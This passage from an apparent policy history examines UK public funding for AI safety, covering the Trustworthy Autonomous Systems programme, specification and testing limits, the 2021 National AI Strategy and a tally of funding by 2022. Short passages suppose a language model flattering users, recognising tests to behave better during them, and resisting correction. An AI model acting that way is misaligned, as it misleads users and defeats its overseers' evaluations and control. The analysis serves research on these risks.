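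The Institute agreed in August to "step up" its defence work, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). It would continue its work on health and the environment where this served the government's aims or its private funders. Some staff had complained to the Charity Commission about the Institute's leadership and what they called a toxic culture. According to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*, Gurr and Innes replied that they were committed to "honesty, integrity and transparency", but did not directly address the allegations of a toxic culture. In March 2026 the Commission gave the trustees formal advice and closed the case without an inquiry.

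Opponents thought the change would defeat the purpose of a national institute. One employee told Packer, in *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, that a single area was "too narrow" when AI could help with so many national priorities. Tim Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee on AI in 2018, also objected. Harin Sellahewa, a computing professor at the University of Buckingham, worried that many academics would no longer be able to contribute, according to the Science Media Centre's expert reaction to the news that the institute's CEO, Dr Jean Innes, was stepping down. The science department replied that an organisation so dependent on public money should expect the government to have a say.

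The Haldane principle protects decisions about individual proposals, so it does little to stop ministers from directing an institute's whole mission, as they were doing here. Chalmers (2025), writing in UnHerd, traced the problem to the coalition government of 2010 to 2015, which he blamed for handing science policy to universities and research councils without deciding what it wanted a national institute to do.

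Innes announced in September 2025 that she would leave. Her successor, George Williamson, came from HM Government Communications Centre, which develops technology for national security, and was due to start in May 2026. In April 2026, UKRI released the results of another review. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports clear evidence of scientific excellence but describes strategic alignment and value for money as "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence, external scientific advice, and an agreement with EPSRC on how to measure value for money. UKRI's summary of their recommendations does not mention AI ethics or the safety of AI systems. UKRI gave the Institute until September 2026 to produce a plan for independent assessors to examine.

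In October, Williamson argued that Britain needs its own AI because other countries could cut off the systems it relies on (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off, says Turing head*). At the end of November, a midterm review found that the Institute was making "positive progress" on value for money (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’*).

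## The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, 2019 to 2024

In October 2019, a few months after the Alan Turing Institute published its guide to AI ethics and safety, UKRI announced the £33 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. It ran until 2024 and funded a coordinating hub, six large university projects called nodes, and many smaller projects. Middleton, a Southampton computer scientist on one of the hub's committees, called it the largest research programme in the world on trustworthy AI and autonomous systems (Middleton, 2021). Its researchers mostly had cars, drones and care robots in mind, but some worked on a problem that alignment researchers share, which is how to specify what a system should do so that people can check whether it does it.

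### How the idea found its money

King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022) calls the programme "community-led". There is some basis for this description, since researchers had proposed the theme through EPSRC's Big Ideas scheme. In 2019, the Strategic Priorities Fund was choosing its second wave of programmes.

Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026), written for UKRI, describes the competition. Chief scientific advisers, the senior scientists in government departments, compared their departments' needs with about 80 ideas from the research councils. They listed 18 favoured proposals, and 14 of these were among the 19 programmes that UKRI funded, so TAS was probably on the list. UKRI had meant to score and rank the bids, but a panel chose by discussion instead. The minutes suggest that the panel spent little time on each bid and hardly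 mentioned the fund's objectives.

Bidders complained that they had too little time to form new partnerships, so many submitted ideas they had already worked out, which Technopolis described as "looking for a home". This helped TAS, because Big Ideas existed to develop proposals until funding became available. A proposal on alignment would also have needed a group of established academics with a plan ready when the fund opened, and preferably a department that wanted the results. The British alignment field was probably too small for that in 2019.

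UKRI and ministers presented the programme as a way to get people to use autonomous systems. *Programme backed by Strategic Priorities Fund aims to ‘address key challenges’*, in Research Professional News, quoted UKRI's aim of "tearing down barriers that can prevent society from trusting and using" them, and gave robots that help elderly people as an example. According to Computer Weekly, the government expected self-driving cars alone to create 320,000 British jobs and £51 billion in economic benefits.

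### The hub and the missing node

The programme's main parts add up roughly to the advertised total:

| Part | UKRI's contribution |
|---|---|
| Hub at Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London | £11.7m |
| Six nodes at about £3m each | £18m |
| Projects on responsibility | up to £3m |
| Total | £32.7m |

Sarvapali Ramchurn of the University of Southampton led the hub. It had more than 60 partners at launch, including BAE Systems, the BBC, Boeing, Microsoft Research and Unilever. Its staff coordinated the nodes, dealt with companies and regulators, trained students and ran their own research.

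The hub also gave away about a third of its budget for small "pump-priming" projects. King's College London put the sum at £4 million and Middleton put it at £5 million, because Middleton gave the full economic cost, of which UKRI pays 80 per cent. Any British research organisation could apply for between £50,000 and £150,000, and the hub expected to fund 25 to 80 projects. One winner was DAISY, which the University of York's *£300k awarded to new projects that will involve end-users to improve trust* (2022) describes as a robot to help assess patients in hospital emergency departments. The robot would take a patient's vital signs and combine them with symptoms and medical history, to shorten waiting times and reduce doctors' workload.

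The hub's managers planned to take ideas for larger "grand challenges" from researchers anywhere in the world and screen them jointly with the nodes and partners. An alignment researcher could have submitted an idea, but would have had to interest a group of mostly roboticists, safety engineers and companies with products to sell.

UKRI's call for nodes, opened in December 2019, sought seven, including one on responsibility. In November 2020 UKRI named six winners, none of them on responsibility. Three months later it opened its separate £3 million call on that topic, with grants of £400,000 to £700,000 each. One node received the same sum, so UKRI had almost certainly turned the seventh node into a set of smaller projects. Some people at the universities still counted seven nodes. Edinburgh Futures Institute, for example, listed responsibility among them when it introduced Edinburgh's.

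It is unclear why no responsibility node won funding in 2020. In the later call, UKRI told applicants to study responsibility as a property of autonomous systems, such as how to trace who is accountable for a machine's decision, and not to propose more general work on responsible innovation. It also made this distinction one of the criteria for judging bids, so the earlier bids may have failed because they blurred it.

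Three projects won funding, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *Funding received for long-term autonomous systems project*. The Institute's own project, RAILS, was about systems that work for years in changing surroundings or that change themselves as they learn. Its researchers planned to write an assurance case for machines that keep learning after deployment. Another project received just over £559,000, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Project to build trust in autonomous machines*. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists worked together on ways to design systems that are more answerable to the people who rely on them.

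### GM crops and fracking

The hub's statement of purpose, *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, begins by stating that "public opinion on complex scientific topics can have dramatic effects on industrial sectors", and gives GM crops, fracking and global warming as examples. It concludes that Britain will benefit from autonomous systems only if they are trustworthy, as judged by formal assurance and certification and by users, industry and the public.

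Roboticists had made the comparison with GM crops at the New Forest workshop in 2010, and EPSRC had adopted responsible innovation with the same controversy in mind. In both cases the concern was that people would reject a technology, and part of the remedy was to make the technology deserve their confidence. That concern gives a funder good reason to pay for safety research, but little reason to pay for arguments that a certain kind of system is too dangerous to build.

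UKRI was also concerned about harm in itself. In the responsibility call, it warned that autonomous systems in uncontrolled surroundings could behave in unexpected ways, with "a very significant harmful and negative impact". It added that such events would affect the systems' acceptability and compromise their deployment in Britain. Concern about harm and concern about deployment led to the same research as long as the systems were cars and robots intended for sale.

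### What the nodes studied

The six nodes had these leaders and questions:

| Node | Leader | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Shane Windsor, University of Bristol | How can anyone certify a system whose function changes? |
| Governance and regulation | Subramanian Ramamoorthy, University of Edinburgh | How can regulators and developers govern autonomous systems better? |
| Resilience | Radu Calinescu, University of York | How can people and machines keep cooperating when people are unpredictable? |
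| Trust | Helen Hastie, Heriot-Watt University | How can a machine win, keep and regain people's trust? |
| Verifiability | Mohammad Reza Mousavi, University of Leicester | How can engineers design a system so that others can check it? |
| Security | Neeraj Suri, Lancaster University | How can a system finish its job safely when something goes wrong or someone attacks it? |

Researchers from across the programme set out the problems behind these questions in a joint paper, *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022). It drew on a September 2021 workshop at which a speaker for each node named that node's hardest problem.

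The functionality node studied systems that learn. Aviation engineers write down what an aircraft must do, build it, test it against that list and certify it. But a drone can learn new manoeuvres from experience, such as landing on a perch in gusty wind. If it keeps learning after certification, the certificate no longer describes it accurately. Abeywickrama and colleagues reviewed the main standards for airborne systems and found that none covered the learning systems that engineers were developing for drones. They wanted a way to certify such systems continuously while in use. The node's researchers also did public outreach. The University of Bristol describes a contest in which schoolchildren designed robots, with the primary school prize going to a robot that does the shopping.

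Hastie's group studied both people and machines. According to Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *ECR Staff to lead Research Nodes*, it planned to use psychology to build systems that learn when people lose trust unnecessarily. For example, an autonomous wheelchair might swerve to avoid a step that its user has not seen. The user may take the swerve for a fault and switch to manual control. A chair that could predict this might announce the step first. Hastie's stated goal was to increase adoption. For that to be safe, the chair must also lower the user's trust when its sensors are unreliable, and researchers at the workshop spoke of bringing trust to "an appropriate level".

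The resilience researchers studied emergencies, when people behave unexpectedly. Psychologists have found that people who feel part of the same group are more likely to help one another in a disaster. A rescue robot that could represent those loyalties could better predict who will stop to help and who will run. Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to represent such a psychological state in software.

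Ramamoorthy's node planned to build tools for regulators and developers and test them in health care, social care and mobile robots. According to the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics, the node aimed to create better ways of governing autonomous systems, and its work included studying how and why such systems fail. Participants in the workshop's governance discussion attributed most failures to the people who designed the machine, decided to deploy it or were supposed to be watching it. On that view, a regulator should map people's responsibilities before choosing technical checks.

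Lancaster University's *TAS-S* describes the systems the security node studied as machines that carry out missions on land, in the air or in water with varying amounts of human help. The node covered public confidence as well as firewalls and encryption, because people also have to believe that a system is secure, and their fears and misunderstandings affect whether they do. Mousavi's verifiability researchers wanted descriptions of a system that a doctor or a driving instructor could read and a proof tool could check. They also wanted to combine proofs done before a system is switched on with checks while it runs, since neither is enough alone for a system that learns.

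### Saying what a system should do

Proofs and tests both need a specification, a statement of what a system must do that is exact enough to check the system against. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, 2023) argued that someone must define trustworthy behaviour before anyone can verify it. Model checking had worked on the convoy agents at Liverpool partly because their rule, that a vehicle must never join without permission, was short and left little to argue about.

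Ordinary driving has no such rule. The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, asks a driver who has overtaken to move back to the left as soon as possible without "cutting in". Suppose an automated car at 25 metres a second passes a lorry at 20. It gains 5 metres every second. If cutting in means leaving the lorry less than two seconds' distance, or 40 metres, the car must stay out for

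40 ÷ 5 = 8 seconds

after it has passed. If one second's distance is enough, it can move back after 4. Now suppose an oncoming car will arrive in 6 seconds. On the stricter reading the automated car should never have started to overtake, and on the looser one the manoeuvre was fine. A model checker can prove that the car obeys either version, but somebody has to choose one, and the Code does not give the number. Learner drivers pick it up from an instructor, one case at a time.

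The Code also tells drivers not to pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down. Whether a car obeys this depends on what the other driver does next. Engineers can calculate how long a gap the car needs if they assume that other cars hold their speed, but there may be no gap long enough if they allow for a driver who speeds up to block it. Abeywickrama and colleagues warned that if a real driver breaks any such assumption, the safety of the whole system is in doubt.

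Their best example is a warehouse robot. Engineers can give a specification to a program, which tries to build a controller that satisfies it whatever the surroundings do. When they required that the robot never hit a wall, the program reported that no such controller exists, because a wall might move and hit the robot. The engineers had to add that walls stay still. A human warehouse worker would not need to be told this, and it is hard to know how many similar assumptions a specification leaves out.

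An assumption can also make a proof too easy. The grocery robot needs 1.4 metres to stop. If its engineers assume that nobody ever steps out less than 1.4 metres ahead of it, they can prove that it never runs into anyone. The proof is valid, but it doesn't apply when a child jumps out of a doorway closer than that.

Even a complete specification may contain conflicting demands. Abeywickrama and colleagues imagined an automated car in a busy market square, with people wandering across the road. Its safest option is to wait until the way is completely clear. If people step into the road at random, at an average of 20 a minute, and the car needs 15 clear seconds to cross, it will wait about seven minutes on average. With 40 people a minute, the average wait is more than nine hours. A human driver creeps forward and people make room, which is a little more dangerous but far more useful. Anyone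 who wants a machine to do the same has to decide how much danger is acceptable for how much progress, and there is no written standard for that decision.

Learned systems make the problem worse, because their designers often specify the task only by example. An AI system that reads X-rays may only be required to agree with radiologists' readings of past images. Researchers elsewhere found that systems trained to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays relied on irrelevant features of the images. Such a system meets its specification on the test images but would be useless in another hospital. The grocery robot that scanned the door code and dumped the bag made the same kind of mistake.

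*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* lists ten open problems, and the programme's researchers deliberately left for later the question of how to express their requirements mathematically. The paper is therefore better evidence of what they found hard than of what they achieved. But by considering driving rules and warehouse robots, they had reached the problem that alignment researchers start from.

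### Why testing falls short

If nobody can write a specification good enough for a proof, engineers might instead run the system many times and see whether anything goes wrong, though this takes more runs than most people expect. The rule used in the report's earlier calculation about missed pedestrians needs explaining.

Suppose a robot fails on a fraction *p* of its deliveries, and that one delivery has no effect on the next. The chance that it completes *n* deliveries without a failure is

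(1 − p)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *n* is 30,000, this comes to 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, or just under 0.05. A robot with that failure rate would therefore have less than a 5 per cent chance of making 30,000 deliveries without a failure. Engineers who see such a record can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. In general, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*.

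A single failure makes the requirement much harder to meet:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A town whose robots make 100 deliveries a day would need 300 days to complete the 30,000 clean runs. If the engineers change the software on day 299, the earlier runs tested the old version, and strictly they should start again. A robot that learns from each delivery changes its own software every day, so by that standard it could never complete the test.

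Rare disasters are much worse. Britain has about five road deaths for every billion miles that vehicles travel. To show that an automated car is no more deadly than that, its makers would need

3 ÷ 5 × 1 billion = 600 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would take about 23 years.

Engineers can simulate most of those miles, and the programme's researchers wanted shared libraries of simulated scenarios. But simulated pedestrians behave as programmed, so a programmer has to specify how people behave, which is one of the ten open problems. Real trials also have gaps, since a year of deliveries in dry weather gives very little evidence about performance on ice.

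Testing has the specification problem too. A tester who sees the car creep forward in the market square cannot report zero failures until someone has decided whether creeping forward counts as one.

### Cars, robots and language models

Universities had to submit outline bids for the nodes by February 2020, three months before OpenAI described GPT-3, so the nodes are unlikely to have been designed around large language models. UKRI's definition of an autonomous system was still wide enough to include these models, since it covered everything from software algorithms to robots, provided that they could make decisions, learn and change their behaviour. In their paper, published five months before ChatGPT was released, Abeywickrama and colleagues discussed driverless cars, drones, swarms of small robots, machines that help people at home or in hospital, and disaster relief, but not chatbots.

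Much of their list also applies to chatbots. Developers train a language model partly to imitate human writing and partly to produce answers that people rate highly. Both require the model to fit human behaviour, as with the X-ray reader, and it can do this by flattering its users. Developers also want the model to be helpful and to avoid harm, goals that conflict about as often as safety and progress do in the market square. They replace the model every few months, so they need the repeated certification that the functionality researchers wanted for drones. If the model can take actions, such as sending emails or running code, a separate program can check each action while it runs.

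The discouraging arithmetic of testing also applies to chatbots. A chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day and fails in 1 in 10,000 of them fails 10,000 times a day. Some users try to make it fail, so testing it on ordinary questions will underestimate the failure rate. A clean test record would be even weaker evidence if the model could recognise a test and behave better during it. Cars do this only when engineers program them to, as Volkswagen's did with some diesel models to cheat in emissions tests.

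Other parts of the research depend on a bounded task. Companies usually restrict an automated car to certain roads, speeds and weather, and Abeywickrama and colleagues noted that engineers rely on such limits to keep the specification manageable. Within these limits, an engineer can measure what matters, such as a gap in metres or a delay in seconds, and can often fall back on stopping the car. A general-purpose language model has no comparable limits, because its selling point is that people can ask it anything. A bank that restricts a chatbot to questions about mortgages restores some limits, because it can list the topics, write rules for each and pass everything else to a member of staff.

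The trust research may even have focused on the wrong problem for chatbots. Hastie's node worried about people losing confidence in a machine without good reason, but with fluent chatbots the greater danger is often that people believe a wrong answer because it is well written. The same psychology could help with both problems, as long as researchers aim to make trust more accurate rather than just increase it.

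The programme's researchers regarded their work as safety research. Abeywickrama and colleagues described its purpose as making autonomous systems "safe, reliable, resilient, ethical, and trusted", and Middleton put safety first among the concerns for both vehicles and health care. They were right about systems of that kind, because a car that misjudges a gap can kill someone now, and preventing that reduces a risk from AI. The claim is much weaker for long-term risk. The ten problems come from systems that fail because their designers forgot something or could not put it into words. None concerns a system that understands what its designers wanted and works against them, or one that resists correction. Better specifications would help with such a system only if it could not find the remaining gaps.

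### What came of it

Each responsibility project had to report its progress to UKRI twice a year, and UKRI promised a plan for monitoring and evaluating the whole programme. In April 2026, Technopolis published its evaluation of the Strategic Priorities Fund. TAS had received £33.9 million of the fund's £831 million, or about 4 per cent. The evaluation's example of TAS's influence is the 2025 Transport AI Action Plan, which set out how the Department for Transport would work with AI. Officials used information from the hub to prepare the plan. This is a real use of the research, though the information could have been anything from a central idea to a paragraph of background.

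Projects across the fund reported an average of 1.78 contributions to public policy per million pounds, against 0.64 across UKRI, and other researchers cited their papers somewhat more often than UKRI papers in general. But these figures also cover research on air pollution, food, mental health and plant disease, so they are weak evidence about TAS. TAS was not among the eight programmes that Technopolis examined in depth and described individually in its technical annex, *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026). By the end of April 2025, only five of the fund's 34 programmes had completed a final evaluation of their impact.

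The brochure for the programme's closing showcase in March 2024, by TAS Hub (2024), gives a better idea of what the money funded. The projects on display included an app that plans routes for electric cars, autonomous systems that protect forests, a personal carbon budget, and artists' "unusual and provocative deployments of robots". Some of these must have involved serious work on trust or reliability. Others were applications of AI that a funder could have supported under almost any heading. By then the University of Southampton was leading the £31 million consortium on responsible AI that ministers had announced the previous June.

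## Strategies that named advanced AI risk without funding it, 2020 to 2022

In September 2021, with the TAS programme already under way, ministers published a ten-year strategy for AI. They wrote that they took the long-term risk of general AI seriously, but they set aside no money for research on it. A group of researchers had published a list of things to fund three months earlier.

### The AI Council and UKRI

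Ministers had formed the AI Council, an advisory committee, on Hall and Pesenti's recommendation. Its members included several people who had already shaped British policy: Hall, Nick Jennings, the Turing Institute's director Adrian Smith, and David Lane, who had co-written the 2014 robotics strategy. The Council's *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021, made 16 recommendations and called above all for a national strategy. Germany had committed €3.1 billion to AI and France €1.5 billion, and the Council wanted Britain to "double down" on what it had already spent.

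The members urged ministers to plan for the next 10 to 50 years, a period that covers most forecasts of human-level AI. But they did not discuss general AI, alignment or catastrophic risk, even though the outside experts they thanked included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the best-known advocates of alignment research.

The AI Council came closest to proposing a safety research programme when it suggested a possible "moonshot" (an ambitious project with a single goal) to develop methods for safe, ethical and explainable AI. It expected this to speed up the use of AI in many industries. The council listed several other ideas for moonshots, including new materials for storing energy, and did not estimate what the AI project would cost. It wrote more about trust, because it thought public scepticism was holding AI back. It suggested a law that would require organisations to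 be open about automated decisions, give the public a say in them and allow regulators to punish abuses.

A month later, UKRI published its own review, *Transforming our world with AI* (2021). It reported that UKRI had more than £1 billion invested in AI, divided into research and innovation, people and skills, and large strategic investments. One of UKRI's aims was "responsible and trustworthy" AI, designed for the real world and informed by public opinion. The aims in the review's summary did not include research on systems more capable than people.

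UKRI was worried that Britain was getting too little out of AI. Its short summary, *AI review*, ranks the country third in the world for AI research and innovation but only eleventh for turning that work into results. In a later UKRI article, *Working to change our world through AI*, an official acknowledged "genuine concerns" about surveillance, manipulated news feeds, biased decisions and lost jobs. These were all effects of AI that people were already using or about to use.

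### A costed proposal from outside

In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), timed for that autumn's Spending Review, in which the Treasury would set departments' budgets. The report covered engineered pandemics as well as AI, and researchers at FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk helped with it. It said that policymakers often talked about bias, transparency and accountability, but that Britain was investing "very few resources" in the full range of dangers that worried AI safety researchers. It also cited a survey in which the median scientist expected human-level AI by 2040, evidence similar to what Cotton-Barratt had given MPs in 2016.

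The most expensive AI request from Ord and his co-authors was for £35 million a year to give researchers free computing power. Many recent advances had needed more computing power than a university could afford, which they thought skewed research towards short-term aims. The annual sum was more than UKRI was giving the TAS programme in total. Researchers in medicine or clean energy could also have used the computers, so it is unclear how much of the money would have helped safety research.

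They also wanted more technical research on AI safety, covering alignment, robustness, interpretability and the assurance of deep learning. Interpretability researchers inspect a neural network's inner workings to see how it makes its choices. Assurance of deep learning means producing strong evidence that a network is robust, which older methods usually can't do.

Public funders were already paying for some work on robustness and assurance, including Kwiatkowska's proofs about neural networks. Alignment and interpretability would have been much newer areas for them.

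Ord and colleagues did not propose a budget for the safety research programme, though they costed smaller proposals, such as £200,000 a year for stress-testing government AI systems. They suggested that the programme could be run by the Turing Institute, the TAS hub at Southampton, or the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a planned £800 million funder of high-risk research. None was an obvious choice for alignment research in 2021. The Turing was about to spend two years on annual core funding, the hub worked mostly with people interested in vehicles and robots, and ARIA did not yet exist.

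The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge supported the request for research money. In an article published the same day, it quoted Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year on reducing existential risks, less than it spent on ice cream.

### The National AI Strategy

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) discusses general AI near the end, in a chapter on governance. It states that the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unpredictable upheaval it could bring to Britain and other countries.

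In an earlier passage, ministers noted that researchers had been promising great things from AI since the 1950s and that the results had always stayed "about 20 years away", but they accepted that worries about safety were not confined to the fringes of the field. They said they would focus first on the effects of existing systems, while also watching how the technology developed and actively steering it in a "human-aligned direction".

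That is a reasonable position for a government that doesn't know when general AI will arrive, and it is much more cautious than Jennings's assurance in 2016 that nobody in the room need worry. But in 2021 nobody knew how to align general AI, so the government could monitor the technology quite cheaply but could not steer it towards alignment.

Ministers made five promises that bore on the risk:

| Promise | Who would carry it out | Money for research |
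|---|---|---|
| Assess long-term AI safety and risks, including by evaluating government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure | The Office for AI, the government's AI policy team | None stated |
| Set up horizon scanning to make government more aware of AI safety | Not stated | None stated |
| Work out how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks | Government, with defence and security bodies and leading researchers | None stated |
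| Consider both narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue | Central government and the security bodies | None stated |
| Support safety through the "emphasis on AI theory" in a new national research programme | UKRI | A programme with no stated budget |

Several of these commitments resemble requests in *Future Proof*, but without the funding. *Future Proof* had asked for £1.5 million a year to bring technical experts into government, and ministers promised to evaluate the expertise government already had. It had asked for £600,000 a year to track progress in AI, and ministers promised to monitor it in a "more precise and timely" way. It had also asked for £35 million a year for computing, and ministers promised a review of how much computing power Britain needed for innovation, commercialisation and deployment. The review's stated purposes did not include safety. The resemblance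 suggests that officials had read the proposals or talked to people who shared them.

Of the five promises, only the research programme would directly pay for university research, and its link to safety was weak. UK Government plans gave the programme five aims, including new AI technologies, skilled staff and wider use of AI by business. The aims mention theory, as "the maths underpinning the theoretical foundations of AI", at the end of a list that starts with low-power AI. Better theory might help researchers predict what a neural network will do, but it might equally help them build a more powerful one. The programme was also meant to overcome technical obstacles to "responsible" and "trustworthy" AI, terms that could cover alignment but that British funders had mostly used for other things.

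Other parts of the strategy were less tentative. Ministers said they were already working with the Turing Institute to update Leslie's 2019 guide for public servants, with interactive workbooks to help them apply it. They also listed the main items in the £2.3 billion the government had invested in AI since 2014, such as £250 million for AI in the NHS and £250 million for connected and autonomous vehicles. The list did not include the TAS programme or any research on general AI.

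Outside readers mostly saw the strategy as a plan for growth. In *Innovation and opportunity*, Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021) described it as a "signalling" document that put innovation first. A University of Birmingham commentary called it "reassuringly familiar" after the Hall-Pesenti review and the AI Council's roadmap.

The lack of a budget in September proves little by itself, because the Spending Review was only a month away and ministers rarely announce new money just before one. The £117 million that UKRI won from the Treasury for a second round of AI doctoral centres is better evidence. By its own account, UKRI had argued that the centres would fill a shortage of skilled people. Some of the students would end up working on safety, at York for example, but nobody had asked for the money for that reason.

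### The Lords committee on extreme risks

The House of Lords had set up a committee in October 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, to examine how the government assessed and planned for "disruptive national hazards". Its members were likely to be receptive to arguments about AI. They included Martin Rees, the astronomer who had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the former defence secretary Des Browne, both of whom had endorsed *Future Proof*. A House of Lords transcript of a session on technology lists four witnesses, including Simon Beard of Rees's centre and Stephen Cave, who ran the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

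A House of Lords committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published in December 2021, covered preparation for disasters of every kind. Its main proposal was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer, a post *Future Proof* had also proposed. Such an office could usefully have made a department answer for the risk from advanced AI, but its job would have been to check plans, not to give grants to universities.

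In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022), the government agreed with "the spirit" of the report and recognised the importance of its findings. This committed it to less than accepting the recommendations would have. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* pointed officials back to the "costed, actionable recommendations" in *Future Proof*.

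### The arts and humanities programme

In 2022 the Arts and Humanities Research Council, another of UKRI's councils, did start a programme on the dangers of AI, putting £8.5 million into research on AI ethics and regulation. It ran the programme with the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies how data and AI affect society. The funding came to about £2.8 million a year over the three years first planned, less than a tenth of what Ord and his co-authors had wanted for computing.

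The council first chose a team to lead the programme and left much of the detail to them. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher, and Ewa Luger, who studies how people deal with AI systems, ran it from the University of Edinburgh, with the BBC as another partner. It was called Bridging Responsible AI Divides, after the gap between academics who write about responsible AI and the people who build, buy or regulate it. The team therefore spent part of the money on fellowships that paired researchers with companies, charities and public bodies, and part on projects about using AI responsibly in particular settings.

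The council justified the programme on grounds of public trust. It said Britain would get the full benefit of AI only if people had confidence in how organisations used it and how regulators controlled it. EPSRC and the designers of the TAS programme had defended responsible innovation in similar terms.

The humanities programme was about AI that organisations were already adopting, and it was not set up to fund technical alignment research. A humanities programme could in principle have contributed to alignment in another way. Even if engineers learn to make a system pursue whatever values they choose, somebody still has to decide whose values those should be, and philosophers have thought about such questions for much longer than computer scientists have.

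### Where things stood in late 2022

In July 2022 ministers shifted their focus slightly further towards present risks, proposing that regulators concentrate on real, identifiable risks from AI rather than hypothetical ones. The proposal concerned regulation and did not rule out research on hypothetical risks, but it shows how little policy had changed because of the sentence about general AI that ministers had written ten months earlier.

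The Office for AI was responsible for coordinating the assessment of long-term risk, and UKRI for a research programme whose work on theory would supposedly help with safety. Neither the strategy nor the other plans published in these years gave anyone responsibility or a budget for research on keeping very capable systems under control. A researcher who wanted public money to study the problem could still apply to EPSRC in responsive mode, as in 2016.

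The Lords debated their committee's report on extreme risks six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. One member recalled joining the committee hoping it would address existential risks, particularly from "new technologies such as artificial intelligence" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). The minister, Lucy Neville-Rolfe, praised the report's quality and called the subject "a matter of great significance" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023). The government had still not announced any money for research on the risk from general AI, though within months it set up a taskforce on the kind of model behind ChatGPT.

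## How the money was divided by the end of 2022

By the end of 2022, British public funders had committed about £59 million to programmes and grants concerned mainly with the dangers of AI. Most of it was for assurance and AI ethics, and a smaller amount was for robustness. The only easily traced alignment research is that of one doctoral student in London, on whom UKRI spent roughly £100,000. The true figure for alignment must be higher, because such work is hard to find in the records, but a large amount would have to be missing for it to match the funding for the other areas.

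### The main programmes

These sums are what funders promised, and universities spent some of the money after 2022.

| Programme | Funder | Years | Public money | Kind of work | Overlaps and splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University projects on autonomous systems | EPSRC and eight partners | From 2012 | up to £16m | Mostly making machines work, some assurance | Cannot be split |
| Responsible innovation framework | EPSRC and the Economic and Social Research Council | About 2011–13 | £0.1m | Ethics | Covered all EPSRC subjects |
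| Alan Turing Institute, first core grant | EPSRC | 2015–20 | £42m | Data science, some ethics and robustness | Cannot be split |
| Doctoral centre at King's and Imperial | UKRI | 2019–27 | about £6.5m | Assurance | Estimate; includes at least one alignment student |
| Doctoral centre at Bath | UKRI | 2019–27 | about £6m | Ethics | Estimate; includes some robot safety |
| Two Turing AI Fellowships | UKRI | From 2021 | £4.5m | Robustness | Part of a £46m scheme |
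| TAS hub and nodes | UKRI | 2020–24 | about £30m | Mostly assurance | Includes ethics and trust research; cannot be split |
| TAS responsibility projects | UKRI | From 2021 | up to £3m | Ethics | Part of the same £33m as the hub and nodes |
| Bridging Responsible AI Divides | Arts and Humanities Research Council | From 2022 | £8.5m | Ethics | Another account gives £3.5m |

Two of these programmes, the 2012 projects and the Turing's core grant, paid mostly for other things, and nobody has published a breakdown. Without them, and with the TAS hub and nodes counted as assurance, the total is

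£36.5 million (assurance) + £17.6 million (ethics) + £4.5 million (robustness) = £58.6 million.

More than half of that came from the TAS programme. A stricter count would exclude some of its projects, such as the route planner for electric cars, which used AI but did not study its dangers.

The ethics figure depends partly on which budget one uses for the arts and humanities programme. When the council appointed Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, the Centre for Technomoral Futures, which Vallor directs, gave the programme's budget as £3.5 million. That may have been only part of the £8.5 million, but if it was the whole commitment at the time, the total falls to about £54 million.

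The robustness figure is probably too low. It combines £3,063,356 for Philip Torr with £1,463,403 for the ARaISE fellowship. Torr's award appears in the University of Oxford's *Turing AI Fellowships*. Yarin Gal and Adrian Weller also held fellowships on related subjects, and if each was worth about £1.5 million, the robustness total would be £7.5 million. But most of the £46 million fellowship scheme does not belong in the count. The UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* lists Gal alongside researchers applying AI to healthcare and to virtual tests for manufacturers.

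Some larger sums are missing from the table for other reasons. The £9 million for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the £93 million for robots in extreme environments are left out because they were not for university research on the dangers of AI. The £117 million for a second round of AI doctoral centres is left out because UKRI had not yet chosen which centres to fund. Smaller projects such as Verifiable Autonomy are also missing, so assurance research got somewhat more than £36.5 million.

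### Compared with all public spending on AI

EPSRC had 179 grants in its "artificial intelligence technologies" research area, worth £157 million, according to the European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a country report compiled in February 2020. The AI Sector Deal had counted 159 grants worth £83 million less than two years earlier. The average grant had therefore grown from £0.52 million to

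£157 million ÷ 179 ≈ £0.88 million.

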